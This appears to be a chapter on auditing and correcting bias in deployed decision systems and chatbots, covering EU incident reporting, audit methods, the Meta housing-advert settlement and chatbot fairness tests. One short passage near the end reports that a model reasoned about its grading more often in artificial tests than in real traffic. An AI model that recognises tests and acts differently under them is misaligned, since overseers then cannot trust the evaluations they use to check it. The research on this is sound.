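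The test requires data on the make-up of everyone who used the system, which the deployer may have but outsiders often do not. The basic version also assumes that reports arrive independently from a stable source, so a news story that prompts one group to complain could set off a false alarm. Finally, the test needs hundreds of reports. A large bank or a national benefits agency could collect that many, but New York City's enforcement agency received so few complaints about hiring tools that it could hardly have used the method.

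### Reporting discrimination to EU authorities

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the national authorities that supervise products on the market. Serious incidents include those that infringe EU law protecting fundamental rights, such as the law against discrimination.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) interprets the reporting duty as covering only infringements that significantly interfere with fundamental rights "on a large scale". Its examples include a recruitment system that excludes candidates by ethnicity or gender, and a credit-scoring system that excludes people with names from a certain region. It gives no number for "large scale", so a tool that wrongly refuses 40 people a month in one city might or might not be reportable.

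A system can cause harm indirectly without making the final decision, for example if software discards qualified women's CVs and the employer reads only the rest. But the draft excludes harm that results from users' unexpected errors. A provider could argue that this exclusion covers caseworkers who overrule a system's score more often for one group, although the applicants suffer the same harm.

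| Event | Who must act | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Serious incident, including large-scale discrimination | Provider reports to the authority | 15 days after becoming aware of it |
| Death | Provider reports to the authority | 10 days |
| Widespread infringement, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Provider reports to the authority | 2 days |
| Deployer identifies a serious incident | Deployer tells the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authorities | Immediately, which the draft reads as 24 hours |
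| Authority receives a report | Authority takes appropriate measures | 7 days |

A biased hiring tool sold in several countries might count as a widespread infringement, which generally means harm to people's collective interests across at least three member states. The draft's examples of collective interests are the environment, public health and democratic institutions. It is unclear whether discrimination qualifies, so a cautious provider would prepare for the two-day limit.

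These deadlines suit a sudden failure better than a slowly widening gap. A provider might become aware of a bias when a chart triggers an alarm, when a reviewer confirms it, or when a lawyer decides that it breaks the law, and these events may be months apart. The monitoring plan should name who decides when the deadline starts to run, and on what evidence. The provider may send an incomplete first report before it understands the cause.

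The provider must also investigate, but it must notify the authorities before changing the system in any way that could affect a later inquiry into the causes. The European Commission gives software updates and changes to log files as examples. A provider that wants to correct a bias quickly should therefore keep a copy of the faulty version and its logs, and notify the authorities before installing the correction.

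Under Article 73, providers of medical devices, and of listed systems that already fall under equivalent reporting rules, need to report only infringements of fundamental rights. The draft applies this to some financial systems and gives the example of a model that uses postcodes and systematically rejects applicants from mostly minority neighbourhoods.

In *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025), the European Commission invited comments until 7 November 2025 and expected the rules to apply from August 2026. Because the high-risk rules have since been postponed, Article 73, like Article 72, should have little practical effect before December 2027.

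### Public incident databases

Anyone can search the AI Incident Database, which a non-profit launched in 2020. Editors group news articles and other public reports about the same event into one entry. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development runs a monitor that uses software to find AI incidents in news coverage. The two collections hold thousands of reports on topics including wrongful arrests after facial recognition, biased hiring tools and fake videos.

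Both depend on journalists, who prefer new, vivid events that are easy to attribute to a well-known company. A lender that refuses an extra 5% of one group every month produces no single event to report. A rise in recorded incidents may also mean only that newspapers are covering AI more. Dai and colleagues exclude these "accident catalogs" from their method because the catalogs focus on one-off, large-scale events instead of many people's experiences of one system.

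Organisations could make incident databases more informative by reporting their own incidents, but Rao and colleagues found that organisations share little such information. For now, the databases are most useful before release or purchase. A hospital choosing a triage tool can look up how similar tools have failed and add tests for those failures. It cannot compare two suppliers by their number of entries, because the larger one will usually attract more coverage.

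### Paired applications, data access and bounties

An outsider can test a system without inside access by sending it matched applications that differ in only one characteristic. In a 2022 study, Kline, Rose and Walters sent about 83,000 invented job applications to 108 of the largest US companies. Employers contacted applicants with distinctively Black names 2.1 percentage points less often than those with distinctively White names. The method measures the whole hiring process, so it cannot separate the software's effect from the recruiter's.

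An audit that uses paired applications also needs many of them. To detect a difference between contact rates of 25% and 23%, the formula given earlier requires about 7,100 applications per group. Most employers have far fewer vacancies than that. An auditor who can see the tool's scores needs far fewer applications, because each pair shows how much the name changed the score. Some tests would also be illegal, since a false benefit claim is fraud even when a researcher files it.

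Auditors with access to data can study real decisions. US law makes lenders publish data on mortgage applications, and Martinez and Kirchner used it to show in 2021 that racial gaps in approvals persisted among applicants with similar finances. The public data leave out credit scores, which lenders said could explain the gaps. A regulator can demand the missing information, and a complaint can justify doing so. In November 2019 a software developer complained publicly that Apple Card had given him 20 times his wife's credit limit. New York's financial regulator examined data on nearly 400,000 applicants and reported in 2021 that it had found no unlawful discrimination.

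In the EU, the amended Article 77 of the AI Act lets equality bodies obtain documents created or kept under the Act. These bodies apply to the market surveillance authority, which must supply the documents in accessible, machine-readable form, requesting them from the provider or deployer if necessary.

A bias bounty pays outsiders to find bias, as software companies pay for reports of security flaws. Twitter ran an early one in 2021. The year before, users had noticed that its software for cropping photos seemed to prefer White faces, although Twitter had tested it for bias before release and found none. Twitter then ran a larger test and found a difference of 4% from equal treatment in favour of White people and 8% in favour of women. It stopped cropping most photos automatically and offered $3,500 for the best demonstration of further harms. The winner showed that the software also preferred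 faces that looked younger, slimmer and lighter-skinned.

Globus-Harris, Kearns and Roth (2022) proposed a stricter design for bias bounties, in which a participant submits a group together with a model that makes fewer errors on that group than the existing model. The organiser checks the claim on data that participants have not seen, which prevents people from winning with a chance pattern. Bounties tend to find harms that a skilled programmer can demonstrate from a copy of the model, and are unlikely to reveal harms that arise where the model is used, such as in a benefits office.

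### The health algorithm that ranked patients by cost

A clear case of outsiders finding a bias that an AI provider had missed comes from US health care. Hospitals and insurers used a commercial algorithm to choose patients for programmes that give extra help to people with complex needs. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues obtained its scores from one large hospital, along with the health records and costs of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients, and published their results in *Science* in October 2019.

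Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. The hospital automatically selected patients for the programme if they scored above a threshold. At that threshold, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Removing this difference would have raised the share of automatically selected patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%.

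The algorithm in the earlier example, which used costs to stand in for need, predicted costs about equally well for both groups. Researchers found the bias only when they compared its scores with patients' health. Complaints would not have revealed it either, because few patients would have known that the programme existed or that a score had kept them out.

The researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients. Black patients had 48,772 more chronic conditions in total than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then tried a version that predicted health as well as cost, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. After publication, New York's insurance and health regulators asked UnitedHealth, whose subsidiary sold the algorithm, to show that the algorithm was not discriminatory or stop using it.

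### Cases from 2025

Massachusetts' attorney general reached a $2.5 million settlement with the student lender Earnest in July 2025. The state alleged that Earnest's model put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage by using the average default rate at each applicant's college, and that the company had failed to test its models for such effects.

A lawsuit against Workday, which supplies hiring software, shows how one person's experience can become a collective claim. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40, sued in 2023 after more than 100 unsuccessful applications to employers that used the software. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed other applicants over 40 to join the age-discrimination claim. Workday denies the allegations, and the ruling did not decide whether the software is biased.

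The National Physical Laboratory tested the face-search software of Britain's Police National Database for the Home Office. In results made public in December 2025, the rate of false matches at one setting was 0.04% for White people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. *The Guardian* and Liberty Investigates then obtained documents showing that police leaders had learned of the bias in September 2024. The leaders had raised the score needed for a match, which reduced the bias but also cut the share of searches that produced a possible match from 56% to 14%. They reversed the decision a month later because forces complained of losing leads.

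## Finding the cause and correcting it

An alarm or a complaint can show that a gap between groups has grown without showing why. The cause might be a faulty data feed, a different mix of applicants or a new cut-off score, and each needs its own correction. An organisation that guesses at the cause may leave the bias in place or introduce a new one. Organisations should first confirm that the gap has grown, limit the harm and find the cause. They should then choose a correction, test it and release it in stages, and finally repair past decisions and add the case to future tests.

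### Confirming the signal and limiting the harm

The reviewer first recalculates the gap from the raw records, because some alarms come from the measurement itself. A batch of outcomes may be missing, for example, or someone may have changed how the software assigns people to groups.

If the figures hold up, the reviewer measures the gap again on cases that arrived after the alarm. The figure that set off the alarm usually overstates the gap, because a measure is most likely to cross its threshold when chance has pushed it up. Suppose the true gap is five points, the standard error of each month's figure is two points, and the alarm sounds above nine. In the months that trigger an alarm, the measured gap averages nearly ten points. The following month it will average five, even if nobody does anything. An agency that installed a useless correction in between would believe it had halved the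 gap.

If a mistake could do irreversible damage, the agency should limit the harm before confirming the signal. Suspending the system returns everyone to the old process and any bias in it. Rolling back to the previous version is quick, but it helps only if the new version caused the gap.

Sending refusals to human review lets approvals continue, but it takes staff time. If the system refuses 900 claims a month and each review takes half an hour, the agency needs 450 hours a month, or about three full-time caseworkers. With only one caseworker, it could review the 300 refusals closest to the cut-off and hold the rest. It should pick them by score, because reviewing only one group's refusals would itself treat claimants differently by group. Human review may also make the gap worse if staff caused it.

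People who rely on a system need to know when it has been turned off. A doctor who expects a warning about high-risk patients may otherwise assume that a patient without one is not at high risk. In their 2022 commentary, Davis and colleagues note that drift has forced hospitals to deactivate commercial tools, and they call for guidance on informing staff while a tool is off.

### Finding the cause

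It makes sense to check the data feed first. The check is quick, a broken feed can produce the same symptoms as other causes, and retraining the model on faulty inputs would build the fault into the next version. The reviewer compares a sample of logged inputs with the original documents, counts missing and zero values in each group, and looks for a date when the figures suddenly changed. Leest and colleagues call a shift caused by a broken feed unnatural drift, while natural drift comes from changes in people's behaviour or in the market.

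If the inputs are sound, the reviewer can replay recent cases. Suppose group B's approval rate has fallen from 31% to 24% in a year, and staff overrides had no net effect on the rate last year. The reviewer runs the latest applicants through last year's system, then adds the changes made since then one at a time.

| What the reviewer runs on the latest group B applicants | Approved | Explanation for the fall |
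|---|---|---|
| Last year's model and cut-off | 30% | Different applicants: 1 point |
| New model, last year's cut-off | 29% | New model: 1 point |
| New model and new cut-off | 25% | New cut-off: 4 points |
| Actual decisions, including overrides | 24% | Staff: 1 point |

Most of the fall comes from the cut-off. The share attributed to each change can depend on the order of the changes, so the reviewer should try another order. The reviewer also needs to replay group A's cases, because a change that lowers approvals equally in both groups does not widen the gap.

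Concept drift, a change in the relationship between inputs and outcomes, does not show up in a replay because the scores stay the same. The reviewer can detect it only once the outcomes are known.

A badly chosen target is the hardest cause to find, because the model may predict it well for every group. To find it, the reviewer has to compare the model's scores with a separate measure of what the organisation cares about, as Obermeyer and colleagues did in their study.

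### Choosing a correction

| Cause | Usual correction | Main cost or risk |
|---|---|---|
| Broken data feed | Repair the feed and rerun the affected cases | The agency may have to reopen many decisions |
| Changed population | Check the model on the new population, and retrain or restrict it if it performs poorly | Few past cases from the new population |
| Changed link between inputs and outcomes | Recalibrate or retrain | Needs recent outcomes, which may take years |
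| Badly chosen target | Predict something else | Needs new data and a new round of testing |
| Threshold | Move it for everyone, or set one for each group | More errors of another kind, and legal limits |
| Staff behaviour | Change the instructions, the screen or the workflow | Staff time, and old habits may return |

Recalibration keeps the model's ranking of people but adjusts the scores to fit recent outcomes. In the earlier example of layoffs, applicants in group B with a score of 0.75 repaid only 60% of the time. Their odds of repaying had fallen by half, from 3:1 to 1.5:1, so the simplest recalibration halves the odds for every score in group B, and a score of 0.90 becomes 0.82.

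More accurate scores do not necessarily narrow the gap between groups. If the lender's cut-off is 0.70, applicants from group B would need an old score of 0.82 to pass after recalibration, so fewer would be approved. Recalibrating everyone together would require no group data, but the scores would remain too high for group B and become too low for group A.

Retraining fits a new model to recent data, so it can learn new patterns. But Davis and colleagues warn that it discards what the old model learned, may fit the quirks of a small sample, and sometimes does no better than recalibration. Software can compare the retrained and recalibrated models and pick the statistically better one, but the comparison does not show whether that model is good enough to use. An update fitted to the whole population can also help the largest group most, as it did in the study of surgical patients.

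Changing the target can help much more. Obermeyer and colleagues trained several models on the same hospital's records to predict different things. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost, and 26.7% when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. The later test with the manufacturer found the 84% reduction described earlier, but it compared only scores, not how many more Black patients received extra help. The new target also has a weakness, because records list only diagnosed illnesses, and people with poor access to care have fewer diagnoses.

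Setting a separate approval cut-off for each group can narrow the gap directly. The lender in an earlier example approved 80% of creditworthy applicants in group A and 50% in group B. Suppose a lower cut-off for group B would close that gap by adding 90 creditworthy borrowers, but would also add 60 who would default. With a profit of $1,000 on each good loan and a loss of $5,000 on each bad one, the change would cost the lender $210,000. The defaulters would also be worse off. Better data on group B might help the lender tell which applicants would repay, which would narrow the gap at a lower cost.

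### When treating groups differently is unlawful

US employers generally cannot set different thresholds by race or sex. Since 1991, Title VII has forbidden them to adjust scores or use different cut-offs on employment tests because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Software that scores applicants probably counts as an employment test. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits lenders from treating applicants differently by race or sex.

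An employer that finds bias in a hiring tool can face more legal risk if it reorders candidates the tool has already ranked than if it changes the tool for future applicants. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against New Haven, which had thrown out the results of a firefighter promotion exam because White candidates had done much better than Black candidates. To discard results for that reason, an employer needs a "strong basis in evidence" that keeping them would expose it to liability for disparate impact. The court left employers free to consider, before giving a test, how to make it fair to everyone.

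EU law allows positive action within limits. In *Kalanke* (1995), the Court of Justice rejected a German rule that gave women automatic priority over equally qualified men in jobs where women were under-represented. The exception in Article 4a of the AI Act covers only the processing of sensitive data and does not make it lawful to treat people differently by ethnicity.

Medicine has more room to use different cut-offs for groups that differ biologically. Many hospitals use a lower cut-off for women than for men in a blood test for heart attacks, because healthy women normally have less of the protein it measures.

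Where the law rules out group thresholds, an organisation can use group data only for testing. It compares several models, inputs or targets, picks one with a smaller gap and similar accuracy, and applies the same rule to everyone. This is usually safer, though a court could still object if the organisation chose the model because of its racial results. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) makes a related point about Meta's system for delivering adverts, which avoids using race or sex directly but, if it works, has the same effect as using them.

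### Threshold adjustment in eight evaluations

Narla tested how well group thresholds work by applying one widely used program, Fairlearn's ThresholdOptimizer, to models for criminal justice, lending, health care, education and other uses. Across eight evaluations, Narla compared the gap between the most and least favoured groups before and after the adjustment.

The adjustment narrowed the gap in 9 of the 14 cases where it had been above 20 points, but widened it in 3 of the 4 where it had been below 5. This suggests that an organisation should measure the gap before correcting it, and leave a small one alone.

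The evidence that the adjustment narrows large gaps is stronger than it looks from the count alone. Four of the five failures depended on tiny groups, including one with a single person in the test data. With groups of fewer than 30 people left out, the adjustment narrowed the gap in 13 of 14 cases. In the remaining failure, the program had chosen its thresholds using the same records the model was trained on. Choosing them using separate records cut the gap from 24 points to less than one. But two of the eight evaluations used the same law school data, so the 14 cases are not all independent.

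The evidence for small gaps is weaker. The four cases came from only two lending datasets, which grouped borrowers by income or type of business instead of race or sex. The three increases were 0.1, 1.1 and 2.2 points.

A correction can make things worse for everyone, as happened with one of the lending models. At first it predicted default for the poorest quarter of borrowers 2.8 times as often as for the richest quarter. After the adjustment the ratio was 0.97, close to equal. But the model now predicted default for about 40% of borrowers in every income group, up from less than 4%, although only 20% defaulted. A lender that refused everyone the model flagged would have turned away many more poor borrowers than before. Some of this increase came from a change in the program's definition of accuracy, but Narla did not separate the effect of that change from the effect of the fairness constraint.

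The loss of accuracy varied widely. On the law school data, the gap shrank by nearly the same amount for three models, but one lost 16 percentage points of accuracy and another lost 1. The program also makes some decisions partly at random, so two identical applicants can receive different answers, which would be hard to explain to the one who was refused.

Narla also simulated what might happen after release by moving each gap 60% of the way back to its original size. A CUSUM chart flagged nine of 21 adjusted models almost at once, because the adjustment had never brought their gaps below ten points. It flagged five more during the simulated drift and missed the other seven, most of which had small gaps throughout. The simulation shows that the chart can detect a correction that wears off, but not how often real corrections wear off.

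### Testing and releasing the correction

The reviewer should test a correction on past cases not used to design it, and look at each group's results as well as the gap between groups. The gap can close because the better-off group now does worse, which researchers call levelling down.

Correcting a gap between two groups can also widen a gap within one of them. Suppose a system approves 20% of older women and 40% each of younger women, older men and younger men, and all four groups are the same size. Women's overall approval rate is 30%, ten points below men's. If a correction raises the rate for younger women to 60%, women and men are equal at 40%. But the rate for older women is still 20%, and the gap between them and younger women has doubled to 40 points. Amsterdam's reweighting had a similar side effect for full-time parents.

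If the correction passes, the organisation can release it in stages, as it would a new system. The offices that don't have it yet will show how far the gap would have shrunk by itself after the alarm. Staff also need to know about the change. Davis and colleagues describe an American surgical risk calculator that displays a banner about recent updates and asks users to report concerns.

Checking whether the correction worked takes time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point fall in the gap, an agency with 600 cases a month from the smaller group needs about two and a half months of data from before the correction and the same from after it. With 60 cases a month, it needs about 25 months of data both before and after. For small groups, the agency may have to rely on case reviews and on evidence that it has removed the cause.

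### Repairing past decisions and closing the case

The organisation also has to find the people the system has already harmed, because correcting the system doesn't help them and most of them don't know about the error. It can run the corrected system on all inputs logged since the bias began and send a caseworker every refused case that the system would now approve.

Suppose an agency refused 9,900 claims in that period. The corrected system would approve 700 of them, and caseworkers confirm that 420 of those claimants were entitled to the benefit. The agency also checks a random 460 of the other 9,200 refusals and finds one more mistake. That suggests about 20 mistakes among the 9,200, though the true number could be as high as 110. If the agency kept finding mistakes in a larger sample, it would have to review all the refusals.

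The agency should correct every wrongful refusal it finds, whichever group the claimant belongs to. It should pay the arrears without requiring a new application, and waive any appeal deadline that passed while the claimant was unaware of the error. If the system approved people by mistake and they had given honest information, the agency should not reclaim the money.

Back payment may not cover the harm if someone lost a home or went into debt. From late 2020, the Dutch government offered at least €30,000 to each parent it recognised as a victim of the childcare benefits scandal. A flat sum spares people from proving every loss, but it undercompensates those who lost most.

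Some decisions are harder to reverse. An employer that wrongly rejected an applicant may have already given the job to someone else. The employer can still offer a new interview, consider the applicant for the next vacancy or pay compensation. However, US employers need legal advice before giving anyone priority because of race or sex.

The organisation can close the case when it has contacted the people affected and the gap has stayed within its limit for a period set in advance. The reviewer then adds the case to the tests for future versions. In the earlier example of misread payslips, the agency could keep the 290 claims from weekly-paid workers, with names removed, and check that each new version reads their income correctly. It should also find out which other systems use the same data feed.

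### Meta's housing adverts

The best-documented attempt to check a correction over several years concerns Meta's adverts. In June 2022 the US Justice Department alleged that Meta's software discriminated by race, sex and other characteristics in selecting who saw housing adverts. Meta denied wrongdoing but settled the same day. Under the Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* (2022), Meta paid a civil penalty of $115,054 and agreed to build a Variance Reduction System. The penalty did not compensate users, and the people who had missed a particular advert would have been very difficult to identify.

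The system compares the people who could have seen an advert with those who did. It counts impressions, meaning individual displays of an advert, and calculates

variance = ½ × the sum over groups of |group's share of the eligible audience − group's share of the advert's impressions|

The eligible audience consists of recently active users who fit the advertiser's criteria, weighted by how many adverts of any kind each has seen in the past 30 days. If this audience is half men and half women, and men receive 40% of an advert's impressions, the variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1), or 10%. The system then raises or lowers Meta's automatic bids for showing the advert to particular users. It uses group totals but not the individual user's race or sex. Meta takes sex from users' profiles and infers race from surnames and zip codes.

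Meta reported its results every four months, and Guidehouse, a consulting firm, checked them. Meta proposed and paid Guidehouse, and the Justice Department approved it. If Meta missed its targets twice in a row, the department could start a dispute that might end in court. The table shows the targets and the May to August 2024 results for housing adverts with more than 1,000 impressions, from Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024).

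| Measure | Target share of adverts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sex, variance of 10% or less | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, variance of 5% or less | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, variance of 10% or less | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, variance of 5% or less | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta also met its targets for adverts with at least 300 impressions. Guidehouse calculated the same percentages, but it used totals that Meta had supplied, so the match confirms Meta's arithmetic but not the underlying data.

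In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested the system from outside the company and found both an effect and a drawback. They bought 36 pairs of identical adverts for products such as hair care, golf and insurance, and labelled one advert in each pair as housing, which switched the system on. In all 18 comparisons by race, the variance was above 10% without the system and below 10% with it. They had to estimate the eligible audience from the average results with the system on, which makes the system look somewhat better than it may be.

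Adverts under the system reached 9.8% fewer people on average and cost 12% more per thousand people reached. In four of six comparisons for the hair-care advert, fewer people in both groups saw it. The system had reduced the variance by levelling down, which the settlement allowed because it did not require the total number of impressions to stay the same.

The measure has other weaknesses. It counts impressions rather than people, so an advert shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman has no variance by sex if the eligible audience is evenly split. Every advert also counts equally towards the targets, however many people see it. Using data on political adverts, Imana and colleagues calculated that Meta could meet the 81% target while leaving out the largest 19% of adverts, which account for 79% of impressions. They did not show that Meta did this. Ebadolahi (2025), in *Addressing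 Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, adds that the system does not check combinations of characteristics, so it could miss a gap that affects only Black women.

Meta voluntarily extended the system to job and credit adverts, without public targets. When Imana and colleagues labelled the hair-care advert as housing, about 43% to 44% of its audience was Black. With a job or credit label, the share was 55% to 60%, not far from the 60% to 65% without the system. The binding targets for housing adverts may explain the difference, though this comparison used only one advert.

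A different correction might have avoided the extra cost. *Into the Unknown* (2026) describes splitting an advert's budget between separate campaigns for different groups, so that the combined audience has the desired make-up. In tests by Imana and colleagues, budget splitting reached more people in every group than Meta's system and cost advertisers less. The settlement bars advertisers from targeting housing adverts by race or sex, so Meta would probably have to run the split itself.

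The settlement's four-year term ran until 27 June 2026. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc* listed no early termination as of November 2025, and *Into the Unknown* still described the system as in use in May 2026. Unless the parties extended the agreement, Meta's duties to meet the targets, report its results and pay a reviewer ended that June. The Fair Housing Act still prohibits discrimination in housing adverts but does not require Meta to publish the figures that would show whether the gap has returned.

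## Monitoring chatbots and other systems that produce open-ended text

Meta could measure its housing adverts because each one either appears on a user's screen or does not. A chatbot asked for a cover letter, by contrast, produces a page of text, and nothing that happens later shows whether it was the right text. Users also bring tasks nobody planned for, and the provider seldom knows which groups those users belong to. An organisation that runs a chatbot therefore can't calculate approval or error rates by group and has to compare the text itself.

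### What bias in generated text can mean

Chatbots can cause two kinds of harm that Maghool and Ceravolo distinguish: allocative harm, in which people lose something such as a job or a loan, and representational harm, in which text or images portray a group unfairly.

| Bias | Example | What a reviewer can compare |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotypes in the text | In the model's stories, nurses are nearly always women | How often each group appears in each role |
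| Different answers for different users | Ashley gets simpler career advice than Brian | Answers to one request under two names, or in two dialects |
| Worse service in some languages | A medical answer is accurate in English and vague in Somali | Accuracy on the same questions in each language |
| Political slant | One party's policy gets an essay, the other's a few bullet points | Answers to mirror-image requests |
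| Unequal treatment of people the model judges | A CV scores lower under a different name | Scores for the same CV under two names |

Evidence on one of these biases is a poor guide to the others. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) summarises earlier work on language models, the systems behind chatbots. Tamkin and colleagues found that women's odds of a favourable decision from a model were about a third higher than men's, while Haim and colleagues found systematic discrimination against women and minorities. Morehouse and colleagues found that GPT-4 showed stereotypes but that these barely affected how it judged cover letters. Poole-Dayan and colleagues found that GPT-4 answered less accurately when a profile described the user as having limited English or little education. Hofmann and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2024 that models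 matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs than speakers of standard English.

### Replaying requests under another name

Eloundou and colleagues studied whether ChatGPT answers people differently because of their names. They used messages that paying users had sent in late 2023 and early 2024.

1. A language model sorted about 11.4 million first messages by task. About 30% fitted one of 66 common tasks, such as writing a cover letter or debugging code, and the researchers kept 1.1 million messages for the study.
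2. ChatGPT answered each message again under names drawn at random from a list of 350, two for each group under comparison.
3. Another model, GPT-4o, read the answers in pairs without knowing which name had produced which. It decided whether giving one answer to a woman and the other to a man would be a harmful stereotype, and if so which way round.
4. The researchers subtracted the pairs that reversed the stereotype from the pairs that fitted it.

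The subtraction is necessary because a chatbot can answer the same request differently each time. One user asked for project ideas for "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. If ChatGPT picks each meaning half the time whatever the name, a quarter of pairs will give teaching to the woman and engineering to the man, and another quarter will do the opposite. The net rate is zero. Now suppose it picks teaching for 60% of women and 40% of men:

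net rate = 0.6 × 0.6 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 20%

When only two answers are possible, the net rate always equals the difference between the groups in how often they receive one of them, so it is an ordinary group gap.

On a random sample of messages, the net rate for gender was below 0.1% for every model. Gaps were larger in open-ended tasks. When users asked for a story, the oldest model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, had a rate above 2%, while every other model stayed below 1% on every task. The researchers found no significant difference in the quality of answers by gender or race. They also tested models before reinforcement learning, the last stage of training, which rewards preferred answers. Across 19 selected tasks, the finished models showed roughly a fifth as much gender stereotyping as the earlier versions.

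Rates were also about twice as high when ChatGPT's memory feature had stored the name as when the user had entered it in a profile. A test that gives the model the name in a different way than the real product does could therefore underestimate the bias.

The researchers could replay only the first message of each conversation, because a different answer would have led the user to write something different next. They used only English messages, two genders and four racial groups. Changing the name does not change the user's spelling, dialect or choice of topic, so the method would miss the weaker answers that Poole-Dayan and colleagues found.

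OpenAI has since turned the study into a narrower routine test. The system card for GPT-5.6, a safety report published with the model in mid-2026, describes a fixed set of more than 600 requests. Each conversation starts with the user giving a typically male or female name, and GPT-4o still judges the answers. The test does not compare racial groups. OpenAI chose requests that had produced a lot of bias in an older model, GPT-4o mini, and divides the result by ten to estimate the bias in ordinary use. That factor may not suit a newer model, which could be less biased on the old requests and more biased on others. Periodically replaying a fresh sample of messages would show whether the factor is still accurate.

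### Classifying live conversations in private

Replay shows only how the model would respond to an invented user, so a provider has to examine live conversations to learn how it responds to real ones. Those conversations may contain medical details or confidential work.

Eloundou and colleagues reduced how much of people's private conversations staff had to read. Software removed personal details from the messages, and a language model then labelled the messages. The researchers published only totals and short general descriptions, such as "debug code", after checking that these revealed nothing about individuals. People checked the model's labels on conversations from two public collections instead of on private ones.

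OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) applied an automated judge to a sample of live traffic and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers showed any sign of political bias. The figure is low partly because few people ask about politics, as OpenAI acknowledges. A rate of 0.01% across all answers would be 1% of the political ones if one answer in 100 concerned politics, and 10% if only one in 1,000 did. A provider should therefore also report the rate among political conversations.

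When biased answers are this rare, the judge's false alarms can outnumber them. If 100 answers in a million are biased and the judge wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the rest, it will raise about 1,000 false alarms. OpenAI's total is low enough that false alarms on that scale are unlikely, but it does not show how many biased answers the judge missed. Finding out requires people to read a sample of conversations, which the method is meant to avoid. One compromise is to ask users who report a bad answer for permission to review that conversation.

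Classifying live answers also cannot directly show unequal treatment, because there is no matching answer to a user from another group for comparison. A user's language is visible in the text, however, so a provider could compare how often users of each language have to repeat a question or receive a refusal, and then check whether their topics also differ.

### Fixed questions for every new version

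A fixed set of questions lets developers compare one version of a model with the next. In late 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each published such a test for political bias. *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes Anthropic's test.

| | OpenAI, October 2025 | Anthropic, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | About 500, covering 100 topics from five political positions each | 1,350 pairs on 150 topics, with each pair taking opposing sides |
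| What lowers the score | Dismissing the user's view, inflaming it, offering the model's own opinion, one-sided coverage, unjustified refusal | Helping one side better than the other |
| Main judge | GPT-5 Thinking | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Measured separately | Each of the five faults | Refusals, and whether answers mention opposing views |

Anthropic's and OpenAI's tests can rate the same model differently. A model that argued passionately for whichever side the user took could do well on Anthropic's main measure, because it would help both sides equally, but it would lose marks on OpenAI's test for inflaming users' views.

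OpenAI found that its GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for bias than their predecessors. Bias was slight on neutral questions and moderate on emotionally charged ones. Charged liberal questions shifted the answers more than charged conservative ones. On Anthropic's test of even-handedness, the scores were 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 95% for Claude Opus 4.1, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4.

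The ranking is only a rough guide. Anthropic ran some models with their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, and ran GPT-5 and Gemini without any. It notes that these instructions can noticeably change how even-handed a model is. The test also covers mostly US politics and scores one answer to one short request, so it would miss a slant that builds up over a long conversation.

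Anthropic still runs the test on new models. Its September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports an even-handedness score of 98.3% without a system prompt, up from 94.9% for the previous version, Mythos 5. Refusals of political requests fell from 5.1% to 2.1%. The gain in even-handedness came from requests for funny political stories and for arguments meant to persuade the user, a detail that a single overall score would not have shown.

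The same card includes an older test of stereotypes, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering. One question describes a 78-year-old and a 22-year-old at a book club and asks which was forgetful. Without further information, the correct answer is "cannot be determined", and Mythos 5.1 got all such questions right. Questions on which a model scores perfectly can still be used to detect deterioration, but not to distinguish good models from better ones. When the text did identify the person, the model answered correctly 89.9% of the time. Some of its errors came from caution, since it was slightly more likely to answer "cannot be determined" when the correct answer would have confirmed a stereotype.

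Scores from different reports cannot safely be compared. Anthropic warns that older models' results shift when it updates its tests, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) contains a similar warning. A reviewer should run the old and new versions of a system on the same questions and score the answers with the same judge.

How likely a model is to recognise a test depends on the questions. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that family, almost never reasoned about how it would be graded when it answered replayed user traffic, but did so much more in some artificial tests. This is a reason to draw test questions from real requests. Publishing the questions, as Anthropic did, lets outsiders repeat the test but also makes it easier for later models to learn the questions in training, so a provider should keep some unpublished.

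### Checking the model that judges

All these methods use a language model to judge the text, because people can't read hundreds of thousands of answers. That model can have biases of its own, such as favoring the answer it reads first or answers written in its own style. In the ChatGPT study, GPT-4o was initially told which group had received each answer, and it labeled nearly any difference a harmful stereotype. When the researchers swapped the groups, it often labeled the same pair harmful again. Hiding the groups reduced the problem, and showing each pair in both orders and averaging the results corrected for the effect of order.

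The researchers then asked people from varied backgrounds to judge some of the same pairs, including 50 for gender. A correlation of 1 would mean the model's ratings rose and fell exactly with people's, and a correlation of 0 would mean the two were unrelated.

| Stereotype | Correlation with people's ratings | Pairs on which both leaned the same way |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 0.86 | 90% |
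| Asian and White people | 0.75 | 68% |
| Black and White people | 0.67 | 74% |
| Hispanic and White people | 0.34 | 42% |

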